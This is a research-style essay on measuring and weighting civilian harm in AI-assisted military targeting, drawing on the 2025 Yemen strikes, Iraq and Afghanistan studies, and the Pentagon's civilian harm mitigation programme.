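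### Israel's case that the gains were worth it

Israeli leaders argue that the campaign's gains outweigh the diplomatic damage. Israel killed Hamas's most senior commanders and destroyed much of its ability to repeat the attack of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died. Netanyahu also credits military pressure with bringing home hostages. The last 20 hostages known to be alive returned in October 2025.

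The arms restrictions give this view some support, because they were small or short-lived. Between 2019 and 2023, the United States supplied 69 per cent of Israel's imports of major arms and Germany 30 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Trump administration released the paused shipment of bombs in January 2025, and Germany lifted its restrictions after less than four months. British exports were a tiny share of the arms Israel bought.

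But the gains were incomplete, and some of the political damage may last. Hamas still controlled part of Gaza after the ceasefire, and the hostages came home under a negotiated deal, so people disagree about how much the fighting contributed to their release. In September 2025 Netanyahu said that Israel faced a kind of isolation and might need a more self-sufficient economy, though he later said he meant mainly weapons production. An assessment made during the war can't include the full effect of younger Americans' views on future military aid. A favourable balance for the whole campaign also doesn't show that each strike did more good than harm. Israel might have achieved most of the same gains with a lower civilian casualty threshold.

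### How people judge deaths caused with AI

Albergotti expects the public to judge deaths caused by automation differently from deaths caused by people, even if autonomous weapons prove safer overall. He compares the weapons to self-driving cars, where a single fatal accident led Uber to shut down its programme. Survey experiments have tested parts of this opinion.

People care how many civilians die, but other concerns can matter more to them. Robert Johns and Graeme Davies (2019) gave Americans and Britons fictional accounts of Western military action and varied the number of civilian deaths. Support was consistently lower when more civilians died, though the effect was moderate. In an experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), nearly 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians to avoid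 an invasion that would kill many American troops.

The use of AI seems to affect whom people blame. In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh described military operations that went wrong, including some that killed civilians, and varied whether the weapon was autonomous. When the weapon was autonomous, people still held political and military leaders responsible, but they also blamed its designers and programmers. This result gives leaders little reason to expect that blaming an algorithm will protect them.

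Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested why Americans dislike autonomous weapons in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. This suggests that a reputation for error would reduce public support for military AI, while convincing evidence of greater accuracy could increase it.

Both experiments concerned weapons that choose their own targets. The public may react differently to software such as Maven, where an officer approves the strike and investigators may take months to work out what the program contributed. The respondents also lived far from the fighting and had never had to decide whether to forgive an army for bombing their street, though their reactions can affect elections and arms sales.

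## Why the harm and its effects are hard to measure

Voters and allied governments can react only to deaths they hear about, and an army can learn only from deaths it records. Both depend on someone counting the deaths, and the counts disagree even for a short, closely watched campaign.

### Five counts of one campaign

Between 15 March and 6 May 2025, US forces bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, in an operation called Rough Rider. At least five organisations have counted the civilians killed. The Pentagon's count became public about sixteen months after the deadliest strikes, when *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026) described a review prepared for Congress. *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (Costs of War, 2026) includes a count by the Yemeni organisation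 Mwatana for Human Rights. The Yemen Data Project, which has logged air raids in Yemen since 2015, has its own figures. Middle East Eye (2025) reported a count by Airwars, and Yeni Yemen's *International Report* gives one from the conflict-monitoring group ACLED.

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 131 | no figure | 461 air strikes |
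| Pentagon | 153 | 243 | 3 strikes that harmed civilians |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 | 39 incidents that harmed civilians |
| Airwars | at least 224 | no figure | no figure |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 467 | 339 strikes |

The counts agree closely about the worst strikes. The Pentagon accepts that 80 civilians died at the Ras Isa fuel port, while Airwars and the Yemen Data Project count 84. Everyone who investigated the strike on a detention centre holding African migrants in Saada puts the death toll at 68. The Pentagon acknowledges five deaths in a third strike, in the capital Sanaa, and Airwars found at least three, according to *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for an anti-war news site.

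Most of the disagreement is about smaller incidents. Mwatana has documented 46 incidents since December 2023, and Common Dreams notes that seven came before this campaign, which leaves 39. The Pentagon has acknowledged three and, DeCamp reports, is still assessing 15 others. The Pentagon's review includes about 74 per cent as many deaths as Mwatana's list but only 8 per cent as many incidents. One incident missing from the review took place on 27 April 2025, when strikes reportedly hit four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa and killed at least 11 civilians, eight of them children.

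Small incidents matter for research on backlash because the estimates from the Iraq war mostly describe reactions to them, with the median Coalition incident killing two civilians. A researcher relying on the Pentagon's record of Yemen could study reactions to a disaster like Ras Isa but not to smaller, more ordinary mistakes.

The number of strikes is uncertain too, perhaps because monitors group bombs into strikes differently. ACLED's figures imply 0.28 civilian deaths per strike and the Yemen Data Project's imply 0.70, about two and a half times as many. That gap is much larger than the rise in deaths per strike in Somalia after Maven arrived. To test whether AI changed the rate, researchers must therefore use one organisation's figures throughout and assume that its methods and its access to the area stayed the same.

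### Who counts as a civilian

ACLED's total is lower than the 148 deaths that the Pentagon accepts for the two worst strikes, so ACLED must have missed some of those victims or not classed them as civilians.

The Pentagon's review used US intelligence, imagery and public reporting, and it accepted an incident if the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Mwatana's researchers visited several of the sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives and other witnesses. They also examined weapon remnants and death certificates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Site visits can establish who a victim was, which is hard to do from the air, but they take time and depend on whoever controls the area.

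Airwars works remotely from local news, social media and official statements. Its *Methodology note* (2023) for Gaza sets out rules based on the ones it applies everywhere. Researchers assume that a victim was a civilian unless a source says otherwise. If sources disagree, the researchers set the minimum for both civilians and fighters at zero. For example, if a strike kills five men whom some sources call farmers and others call fighters, they record zero to five civilians and zero to five fighters.

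They also grade each incident. "Confirmed" means the attacker has accepted responsibility, and "fair" generally means at least two sources report the harm credibly. Incidents with too few sources are "weak", and those where sources blame different sides are "contested". Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen*, which covers two decades of strikes, gives a headline range of 443 to 642 civilian deaths from 97 confirmed or fair incidents. Adding the 56 weak and contested incidents would raise the range to between 542 and 828.

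A minimum of this kind is a cautious estimate, but the true number of civilian deaths could still be lower. An article in The Conversation about British strikes in Iraq and Syria argues that independent monitors probably count some fighters as civilians, because they don't tally combatant deaths separately. The true number could also be higher, since some deaths go unreported.

Official totals depend on definitions and on how much effort goes into investigating deaths. The Pentagon's count for 2025 leaves out everyone killed in its air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Before the review, US forces had confirmed only 13 civilian deaths from all their operations in Yemen. The review raised that total more than twelvefold without any new strikes, so a rise in the official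 figure can result from more investigation rather than more harm.

### Why governments hide what hurts them most

Some deaths go unrecorded by accident, but governments also conceal deaths, in a pattern that can mislead researchers. *Strategic Reporting* (Gibilisco and Steinberg, 2023) models this concealment as a game between a government, a watchdog group and an observer whose support the government needs, such as a villager with information or a voter at home.

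The government knows whether an operation killed civilians. It can admit the deaths or carry on as if nothing had happened. The watchdog then decides how hard to investigate, and it tries harder when investigating is cheap or when it expects to expose a cover-up. An observer who knew everything would give this much support:

support = *β* − *γ* (if civilians died) − *κ* (if the government also hid it)

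Here *β* is the government's normal popularity, *γ* is the support it loses over the deaths, and *κ* is the further support it loses for lying about them.

When *γ* is small, the government always tells the truth, because the deaths hurt it less than a cover-up might. When *γ* is large enough, it never admits harm. In between, it admits some incidents and hides others. The observer knows this, so each time the government reports no harm, the observer suspects a lie with some probability *μ*. As a result, even a true report of no harm earns less support than it should.

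That suspicion spoils the obvious way to measure backlash, which is to compare support after admitted deaths with support after operations that were reportedly clean. The second group's support is already depressed, so the comparison gives

estimated loss = *γ* − (*γ* + *κ*) × *μ*

The table applies Gibilisco and Steinberg's formulas to an invented case. One operation in five kills civilians, a cover-up lowers support by 20 points, and the government cares equally about its support before and after an investigation. The watchdog has a 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding out what happened.

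| True loss of support from the deaths | Share of incidents the government hides | Loss a researcher would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | none | 5 points |
| 10 points | 37% | 7.4 points |
| 15 points | 92% | 8.4 points |
| 20 points | all | no estimate possible |

The true loss triples between the first row and the third, but the estimate rises by only about two-thirds. In the last row, the official data contain no admitted incidents. The estimate therefore understates the loss most where backlash is strongest, and it would do so even if researchers measured support perfectly.

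A watchdog's data doesn't fully solve the problem of governments hiding civilian harm. When investigating becomes more expensive or dangerous, watchdogs find less, and governments hide more because they are less likely to be caught. Both counts then fall. If the official and independent totals are close, both could be accurate, or both could be too low because nobody could reach the sites.

Gibilisco and Steinberg base their assumptions on India's war with Maoist rebels and on US drone strikes, but they do not test their model on either. They also assume that the government knows the truth. In practice an army can undercount civilian harm by not looking for it, as the Pentagon did when its reviewers never contacted the survivor of the Barisha strike. People who live beside a bombed house don't need an official report to know who died there, so the model fits voters and distant villagers better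 than the victims' neighbours.

The Iraq estimates are less exposed to this problem because Condra and Shapiro took civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, an independent group. The Afghan study relied on ISAF's own records. Officers had less reason to hide things in these internal files than in public statements, but soldiers who fear an investigation may still leave deaths out.

### What a record of AI use would need

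Outsiders can often find out who died in a strike, since neighbours can name the victims and photograph bomb fragments, but not whether software helped an analyst choose the target. Shabibi points out that Maven's reported part in the Barisha strike became public only years later. Until then, any study comparing strikes with and without AI would have counted it among those without.

AI's effect depends on the rules around its use, so a yes-or-no answer about its role in each strike would not be enough to measure it. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI amplified existing failures in Gaza rather than causing the high death toll by itself. If that is right, there may be no single count of the deaths due to AI.

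In a hypothetical campaign, an army carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, for 50 deaths. Software triples the number of strikes, and looser rules double the deaths per strike. Together they produce 300 deaths, 250 more than before. If the software came first, it added 100 deaths, raising the total from 50 to 150. If the looser rules came first, they raised the total to 100, and the software then added 200. Both calculations are correct because the software's effect depends on the rules in force. A commander can usefully know how many deaths the software adds under a particular set of rules, but this requires records of both the software's use and the rules.

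An army could settle much of this by keeping the following for every target that anyone proposed, including those it refused to strike.

| What to record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Which software contributed, and at which step | Whether tools that find targets have different effects from tools that warn about civilians |
| The software's raw score and the cutoff in force | What happened to very similar targets on either side of the cutoff |
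| How long the reviewer took and what they decided | Whether people catch the software's mistakes |
| Expected civilian deaths and the rules of engagement | Whether looser rules explain a rise in harm |
| The harm found afterwards, including none | How often strikes of each kind harm civilians |
| Attacks, tips and displacement nearby over the following months | Whether people reacted |

A useful record includes refused targets, because they show what the software would have led to without human review. It also includes strikes that harmed nobody, since readers can't tell how common disasters are from a file containing only disasters.

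Armed forces have a fair reason not to publish all these records, since an enemy who knew the cutoffs could try to stay below them. But they could let researchers with security clearance analyse the records and publish only the totals.

### Heavy fighting raises both harm and attacks

Even perfect records would not be enough to show that civilian deaths caused later attacks. In a quiet valley, troops might kill one civilian in a month and insurgents might attack five times. In the next valley, during an offensive, troops might kill ten civilians and insurgents might attack 50 times. Comparing the valleys would give five extra attacks for each additional civilian killed, even if nobody in either valley had reacted to the deaths.

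Uneven reporting can produce the same illusion. Gibilisco and Steinberg cite research by Nils Weidmann on how errors in conflict data vary with mobile phone coverage. A valley with good coverage will have more reported deaths and attacks than an equally violent valley without it.

Researchers can reduce these errors, but the remaining uncertainty can be huge, as the sixtyfold gap between the two Iraq estimates shows. AI use could rise along with both harm and attacks if commanders send their newest software where fighting is heaviest.

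The software could also help solve this measurement problem. Dell and Querubin could isolate the effect of bombing in Vietnam because a computer had put nearly identical hamlets on different sides of a cutoff. Current targeting has similar cutoffs. If the civilian casualty threshold is 15, commanders will approve many strikes expected to kill 14 civilians and refuse many expected to kill 16. The places should otherwise be much alike, so a later difference in attacks between them would probably be due to the strikes.

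This approach would fail if staff who wanted approval lowered their estimates from 16 to 14, although an unusually high number of 14s in the records would reveal the changes. It also requires the military to save the original numbers, which it failed to do with the hamlet scores.

### Weeks of attacks and years of war

A strike that raises attacks for two months may or may not make the war harder to win, and Condra and Shapiro acknowledge that their weekly counts can't show which. Even a fall in attacks might mean that the insurgents have won and have nobody left to fight. Taliban attacks on US troops stopped after August 2021 because the troops had left and the Taliban were running the country.

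The Yemen campaign looks different depending on when one measures it. It ended with a ceasefire on 6 May 2025, and according to Yeni Yemen, the bombing forced the Houthis to stop their attacks in the Red Sea. DeCamp, who is much more critical, writes that they kept blockading Israeli shipping and striking Israel. Finley reports that by August 2026 they were attacking Yemeni government forces, Saudi oil facilities and Saudi ships. The Yemen Data Project describes sweeping Houthi gains along the Red Sea coast in the ground war that followed.

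A count of attacks on US ships in the summer of 2025 could have suggested success, while a map from a year later would have shown the Houthis in a stronger position. Neither would show whether the civilian deaths at Ras Isa or Saada made any difference. By the second summer, the United States had fought Iran, the Houthis' main backer, and Saudi Arabia had resumed bombing Yemen, both of which could also have affected the Houthis' strength.

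Measures closer to the strategic goal usually have fewer observations. Condra and Shapiro could compare 27,456 district-weeks, but the Iraq war had only one outcome. The Vietnam data on taxes and schools are closer to the goal than attack counts and still cover thousands of hamlets. An army would have to collect such information for years, and in an air war it may have nobody on the ground to do it.

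### The Pentagon's plan to keep better records

The US military has known for some time that it records civilian harm poorly. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) admits that the department had never kept a comprehensive, department-wide database of such harm. The plan also warns that "hard-earned tactical and operational successes may ultimately end in strategic failure" if forces neglect the protection of civilians.

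Several of its eleven objectives dealt with the gaps described above. The regional and specialist headquarters that run US operations would receive teams to map where civilians live and what they depend on. Red teams, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, would look for mistaken identifications and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Investigators would follow common procedures and draw on more sources. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with about 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 later, would analyse the results and pass on the lessons.

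The main part of the plan for measuring harm was a single data platform. It would hold reports of possible harm, including those from the public, as well as investigation findings and any payments to victims. It would also store operational data on strikes, whether or not anyone had alleged harm, and command systems would send it the "digital footprint" of each operation. This would have given investigators many of the records in the table above, but the plan did not include a record of what AI had contributed.

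Another task was to add information about civilians to the national intelligence databases that planners consult. The outdated entry for the school in Minab needed this kind of correction.

The plan expected US commands to use the platform as their authoritative record in the 2025 budget year. The Department of Defense's instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (December 2023) made the approach standing policy. But progress was slow. The Stimson Center (2024), a research institute, found that the Pentagon had focused mainly on setting up offices and policies and on hiring, for which the plan called for 166 new staff.

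### What became of the plan

The Center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It also scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, said the Center survives mostly so that officials can say they are obeying the law.

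An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration cannot abolish the Center without new legislation, because Congress ordered the Pentagon to create it. In July 2026, lawmakers warned that the Pentagon might be breaking the law by withholding funds from work to protect civilians (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

Military commanders objected as well as politicians. When Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025, they all wanted to keep the programme intact (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it. A month later the Pentagon sent no delegation when an international group on protecting civilians, which the United States had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent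 as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

Nobody can say how many lives the full programme would have saved. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials who said it would almost certainly have reduced the previous year's harm. But Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Turse that the programme's Center had very little time to show its value. David Deptula, the retired general, doubts that targeting methods built for counterinsurgency would be much use against China, where US forces might face thousands of targets a day. The plan's drafters insisted that it could be scaled up to large wars, and its data platform would have been the natural way to settle the disagreement.

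The Center is also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, which could sort through reports of harm much faster than nine people can. To check the assistant's judgements, the Center would need to test it on past incidents where investigators had already established what happened, and it would look for those incidents in a database of harm records.

Missing records would also distort any attempt to learn from a campaign. If developers used the official record of Yemen to train a model that predicts which strikes will harm civilians, only three of the 339 strikes, fewer than one in a hundred, would be labelled harmful. Mwatana's 39 incidents suggest a rate of more than one in ten, although an incident may involve several strikes. Unless the Pentagon's pending reviews change the record, the developers would label the bombing of the four homes in Thaqban as having harmed nobody,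 and a commander reading the same record would have no reason to correct them.

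## Writing the cost of civilian harm into the objective

Even if an army kept perfect records of its strikes and their aftermath, its software would keep recommending the same targets until someone changed how it ranks them. The simplest change is to subtract a penalty for civilian harm from each target's score. A programmer could do that in an afternoon, but the army would first have to decide how large the penalty should be and whether to rule out some strikes regardless of their value.

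### Two rankings of the same strikes

Let *M* be the tactical value of a proposed strike and *H* the civilian harm that staff expect from it. The penalty weight, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), sets how much each unit of expected harm subtracts from the strike's value. An army that considers only tactical value approves any strike with *M* above zero. An army that also counts civilian harm approves a strike only if

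*M* − λ*H* > 0

The two armies disagree about every strike whose tactical value, *M*, is positive but smaller than λ*H*. In this invented list, *M* is in points, *H* is in expected deaths, and the penalty weight, λ, is one point per death.

| Proposed strike | *M* | *H* | *M* − *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander in an apartment block | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Weapons store | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Rocket truck on an empty road | 5 | 0 | +5 |
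| Lookout on a market roof | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The first army approves all four strikes and starts with the commander. The second approves only the truck and the weapons store, in that order. If it lowered the weight to 0.7, it would also approve the strike on the commander, but it would not approve the one on the lookout until the weight fell below a third. Small changes in the weight can therefore determine whether an army approves strikes on important targets in crowded places.

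For λ to represent backlash, it has to equal *b*, the strategic loss from each unit of harm, and *M* has to be measured in the same unit as that loss. Insurgent attacks are the most practical unit, because researchers have estimated how many follow a civilian death.

### Three deaths in an average Iraqi district

Suppose a strike would prevent one insurgent attack next week and kill three civilians, in a district with Iraq's average population of about 277,000. The table applies Condra and Shapiro's two estimates for Iraq, and both ends of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the matched estimate. The last column gives the number of civilian deaths at which the extra attacks would equal the one prevented.

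| Estimate | Extra attacks next week | Net change in attacks | Break-even deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1.33 | +0.33 | 2.3 |
| Matched, low end | 0.67 | −0.33 | 4.5 |
| Matched, high end | 2.00 | +1.00 | 1.5 |
| Regression | 0.02 | −0.98 | 134 |

An army would reject the strike if it relied on the matched estimate and approve it if it relied on the regression. Even the matched estimate still leaves some doubt, because its interval includes the one attack the strike would prevent.

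An army that used the regression estimate as its only penalty for civilian deaths would approve killing 133 civilians to prevent a single attack, a decision few officers would defend in public. The arithmetic is correct, so either the estimate is wrong or the penalty should count more than future attacks.

The example also counts only one week of extra attacks, although the rise lasted between two and five weeks. If the rise stayed at 1.33 extra attacks a week, three deaths would lead to between 2.7 and 6.7 extra attacks. But destroying a bomb-making cell could also prevent attacks for several weeks, so a fair comparison must count the attacks caused and the attacks prevented over the same period.

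Using these estimates as a penalty can also make a strike look better than it is. Some of the operations that killed Iraqi civilians also killed insurgents, which would have prevented some attacks. The measured rise is what remained after that benefit. An army that adds the full tactical value of a strike and subtracts only this net rise counts part of the benefit twice.

### Penalties, caps and strict priority

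A penalty is only one way to put civilian harm into an objective. An army could instead cap expected civilian deaths per strike or total civilian deaths over a campaign. It could also give civilian protection strict priority, so that tactical value only decides between options with equal expected harm.

The differences are clearest when the number of proposals grows. Suppose staff propose ten strikes, each expected to kill two civilians, with tactical values from 1 to 10 points. Then new software proposes 100 strikes, ten at each value, with the same expected deaths per strike.

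| Rule | Approved from 10 proposals | Expected deaths | Approved from 100 proposals | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical value only | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Cap of 3 deaths per strike | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Penalty of 2.75 points per death | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Cap of 10 deaths per campaign | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Strict priority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap per strike makes no difference here because every proposal is below it. The penalty removes the less valuable half of the list, but total deaths still rise tenfold when the number of proposals does. That would be acceptable if each death did the army the same harm. If residents react to how often strikes kill people, the penalty's weight on each death should rise as the campaign goes on.

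Under the campaign cap, the army gets the most tactical value by approving the strikes with the highest value per expected death until expected deaths reach ten. With ten proposals, it approves those worth 6 to 10 points. With 100, it approves five worth 10 points each and rejects five others worth the same. The least valuable approved strike offers 3 points per expected death in the first case and 5 in the second. A campaign cap therefore works like a penalty weight that rises automatically as software finds more targets.

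A cap on civilian deaths over a whole campaign has practical drawbacks. The army may use up its allowance in the first week, leaving no room for a later strike on a more important target, such as the enemy's main missile store. Commanders may treat the unused part as deaths they are entitled to cause. Whoever set the cap can also raise it, probably when the war is going badly and restraint is least popular.

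Strict priority for minimising civilian harm, taken literally, stops the army from striking at all, since not striking has the lowest expected harm. It works better as a rule for choosing how to attack a target that commanders have already decided to attack. Staff would look for the weapon and time of day that put the fewest civilians at risk, and only then consider convenience. This resembles the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

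When *H* is uncertain, a penalty or cap based on its expected value ignores the risk of a disaster. Suppose one strike will certainly kill three civilians, while another has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing 30. Both have an expected toll of three, so an ordinary penalty treats them alike, and both pass a cap of five expected deaths. But a single disaster can do far more political damage than many small incidents, as the strike on the school in Minab did. An army could allow for this by penalising the square of the number of deaths, which makes the average penalty 9 for the first strike and 90 for the second. It could also replace the cap on expected deaths with a requirement of, say, 95 per cent confidence that a strike will kill no more than five civilians, which the second strike would not meet.

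With a campaign cap, an army can correct for bad forecasts by deducting the deaths that investigators find. If a strike forecast to kill two people kills eight, the remaining allowance shrinks by eight. But this gives the army a reason not to investigate. The Pentagon recorded three incidents that harmed civilians in the Yemen campaign, while Mwatana listed 39, so commanders would have had more allowance left under the Pentagon's count.

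### Why the best-looking strikes are worse than they look

Once an army ranks strikes by their estimated civilian harm, Goodhart's law applies to the estimates in two ways. People may manipulate them. Even if nobody does, choosing the strikes with the lowest estimates favours those whose harm the software has underestimated.

Suppose there are 90 proposed strikes of equal tactical value. Thirty would each kill two civilians on average, another 30 would each kill four and the last 30 would each kill six. The software's estimate is right for a third of each group, two deaths too low for another third and two too high for the rest. Its errors cancel out over the list, so an auditor who compared the average estimate with the average death toll would find nothing wrong.

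| Estimated deaths per strike | Number of strikes | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 |

The army approves the 30 strikes with the lowest estimates. They kill 80 people, whereas 30 strikes chosen at random would have killed 120, so the ranking helped. But the software forecast only 40 deaths, because 20 of the 30 estimates were too low, ten were right and none was too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

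The forecast becomes more misleading as the list grows. If the software proposes 900 strikes with the same mix of errors and the army still carries out 30, it can choose 30 that all have an estimate of zero. The true toll falls from 80 to 60, but the forecast falls from 40 to zero, so commanders would believe they had eliminated civilian harm. Tactical value has the same problem in reverse, because strikes whose value the software has overestimated rise to the top of the list.

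If the army knows how reliable its estimates are, it can correct them. In this example it should halve each estimate and add two, which turns 0 into 2 and 8 into 6. This correction gives the true total of 80 for the 30 approved strikes. Estimates based on old images or a poorly mapped neighbourhood need a larger correction towards the average, so that ignorance about who lives there doesn't make a strike look safe. To work out the size of the correction, the army has to compare past estimates with the deaths that investigators later found, including for strikes that nobody complained about.

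### Relabelled civilians and late effects

Penalties also tempt people to change who counts as a civilian. Suppose a strike kills two fighters and three civilians, and each dead fighter adds one point while each dead civilian subtracts one. The strike scores −1, but if an analyst records two of the civilians as fighters, it scores +3. Each changed label adds two points, one for the extra fighter and one for the civilian no longer counted. A larger penalty increases the temptation, so an army that raises the penalty also needs to be stricter about who does the counting.

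A model can produce a similar error without anyone being dishonest. Devitt (2022) argues that AI amplifies whatever priorities people build into it. If engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected objects, the system will be worse at detecting what it should spare. A penalty for civilian harm cannot make up for this, because if the software fails to detect the family in a house, it multiplies the penalty's weight by zero expected casualties.

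Software can't easily learn the penalty from what happens after strikes, because the effects arrive late. Suppose a strike prevents one attack in the first week but causes 0.2 extra attacks a week for 14 weeks. The net effect is 0.8 fewer attacks in the first week but 1.8 more over the whole period. A model that learns from the first week's results will recommend more such strikes. If developers wait 14 weeks, hundreds of other strikes will have taken place nearby, and nobody will know which strike caused which attack.

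A district's attack count also misses effects that appear elsewhere, such as in a city to which militants have moved or in an allied parliament. Software that adjusted itself to local attacks could recreate the feedback loop of Vietnam's hamlet scores. It would be safer for analysts to set the weight from studies of whole campaigns and revise it every few months than for the software to adjust it after every strike.

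### When the victims cannot retaliate

If the penalty weight on civilian harm reflects only backlash, it falls to zero wherever people have no way to damage the attacker's interests in return, and it can even become negative. Insurgent attacks fell in the Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled at random, so software that aimed only to reduce attacks over the next few months would recommend more random shelling.

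The strategic case for restraint also weakens when an army stops trying to win over the population. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) says that US commanders in counterinsurgency had protected civilians partly because doing so helped them win, but in the campaign against Islamic State they put more emphasis on saving many people by winning quickly. General Stephen Townsend said in March 2017 that the best way to end the suffering was to win in Mosul and Raqqa "and do it fast".

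This reasoning still counts civilian lives, and it could be right, since Islamic State was killing people in both cities. But it weighs deaths that staff can estimate against lives that a faster victory might save, which are much harder to estimate. An optimistic forecast of lives saved could justify almost any bombing. The fighting caused heavy losses of civilian life and infrastructure, as *The Human Factor* (2022) notes, and rebuilding after a war takes decades.

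One reply is that legal and moral limits should not depend on the penalty at all. They should be separate constraints:

maximise *M* − *bH*, but only among strikes that satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions

None of these legal principles depends on *b*. Random shelling violates distinction even if it reduces attacks. Killing 133 civilians to prevent one attack would very probably be disproportionate, whichever Iraq estimate is right. An army can also set stricter limits on moral grounds.

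A constraint has to remove unlawful strikes before the software ranks the options. A very large penalty would not have the same effect, because a high enough estimate of a target's tactical value can outweigh any finite penalty. Targets near the top of a long list are also especially likely to have had their value overestimated.

Software cannot easily judge proportionality, though, and Dorsey thinks no number can settle it in advance. The history of casualty thresholds supports this view. Strikes reportedly needed top-level approval at 30 expected deaths in Iraq in 2003 and at 35 in urban areas of Afghanistan in 2008, although the legal principle had not changed. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) says, however, that the principle "all but necessitates" a utilitarian calculation, because commanders must weigh potential harm against military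 value. Both points can be true, because a commander needs a good estimate of the deaths but must still judge whether the military value justifies them.

### How much to leave to commanders

Some people would go further and let commanders judge the strategic damage from civilian harm as well. The backlash from a death differs greatly between places, and a commander may know something that no database contains, such as that a local elder is about to break with the insurgents. Dorsey thinks people are better than software at interpreting ambiguous situations and an opponent's intentions. She also warns that the first number people see can pull their later judgement towards it, which is called anchoring bias, and that commanders could lose the skill of weighing harm if software always does it for them.

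Armies have also tended to neglect knowledge that doesn't fit their data. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used Human Terrain Teams to gather cultural knowledge to inform commanders' choices. According to Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, the forces arguably set this work aside as remote surveillance and targeting came to dominate the wars. A formula for backlash would probably leave out the same kind of knowledge.

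But refusing to choose a penalty weight for civilian harm sets it to zero if the program ranks strikes by tactical value alone. A commander with an hour to review 100 proposals will look mostly at the top of the list and may never reach the slightly less valuable strikes that would harm no civilians. Commanders may also apply very different weights without knowing it.

Writing down the weight given to civilian harm makes someone responsible for it. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who separates accidents from civilian deaths that follow predictably from an army's rules, procedures and choice of weapons. Crawford argues that people often mistake the predictable deaths for accidents. That mistake is harder to make when a general has signed a document stating how many expected deaths a target of a given value can justify.

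A reasonable compromise would be to show commanders the tactical value and the expected harm separately, each with a range, instead of a single score. The senior commander would choose and record how much weight to give harm against tactical value for the campaign. Officers could depart from the resulting ranking in either direction if they gave a reason. Those reasons would also give analysts evidence that the weight was wrong for a particular district.

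### The 2009 tactical directive

ISAF, the international force in Afghanistan, once ordered a change to its objective. In May 2009, US aircraft bombed the village of Garani during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians. The American inquiry found the strikes lawful. But it recommended that troops treat avoiding civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success" unless they faced a direct or imminent threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009).

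General Stanley McChrystal took command that June and soon issued a new tactical directive. In it, he warned against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians and alienating the population. He told commanders to scrutinise and limit the use of force against homes, such as close air support (air strikes supporting ground troops). The directive was deliberately general because nobody could foresee every situation, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*. In effect, McChrystal raised the penalty weight without giving it a number and left officers to apply it.

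Civilian deaths caused by the coalition and its Afghan allies then fell. The United Nations counted 828 in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, although the number of US troops roughly tripled over that time. Deaths from air strikes fell from 552 in 2008 to 171 in 2010, while deaths from all other causes barely changed, from 276 to 269. The directive restricted air strikes most clearly, so this pattern is good evidence that it worked. It isn't proof, because the coalition changed other parts of its strategy in the same period and the directive didn't take effect until halfway through 2009.

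It is much harder to say whether the directive reduced insurgent attacks, because overall violence kept rising. Suppose the 388 fewer deaths in 2010 than in 2008 correspond to about 194 typical incidents with two victims each. The published estimates of one to six extra attacks per incident would then imply that restraint prevented about 200 to 1,200 attacks. Afghanistan had more than 10,000 violent incidents a year, so a general escalation could easily hide a reduction of that size.

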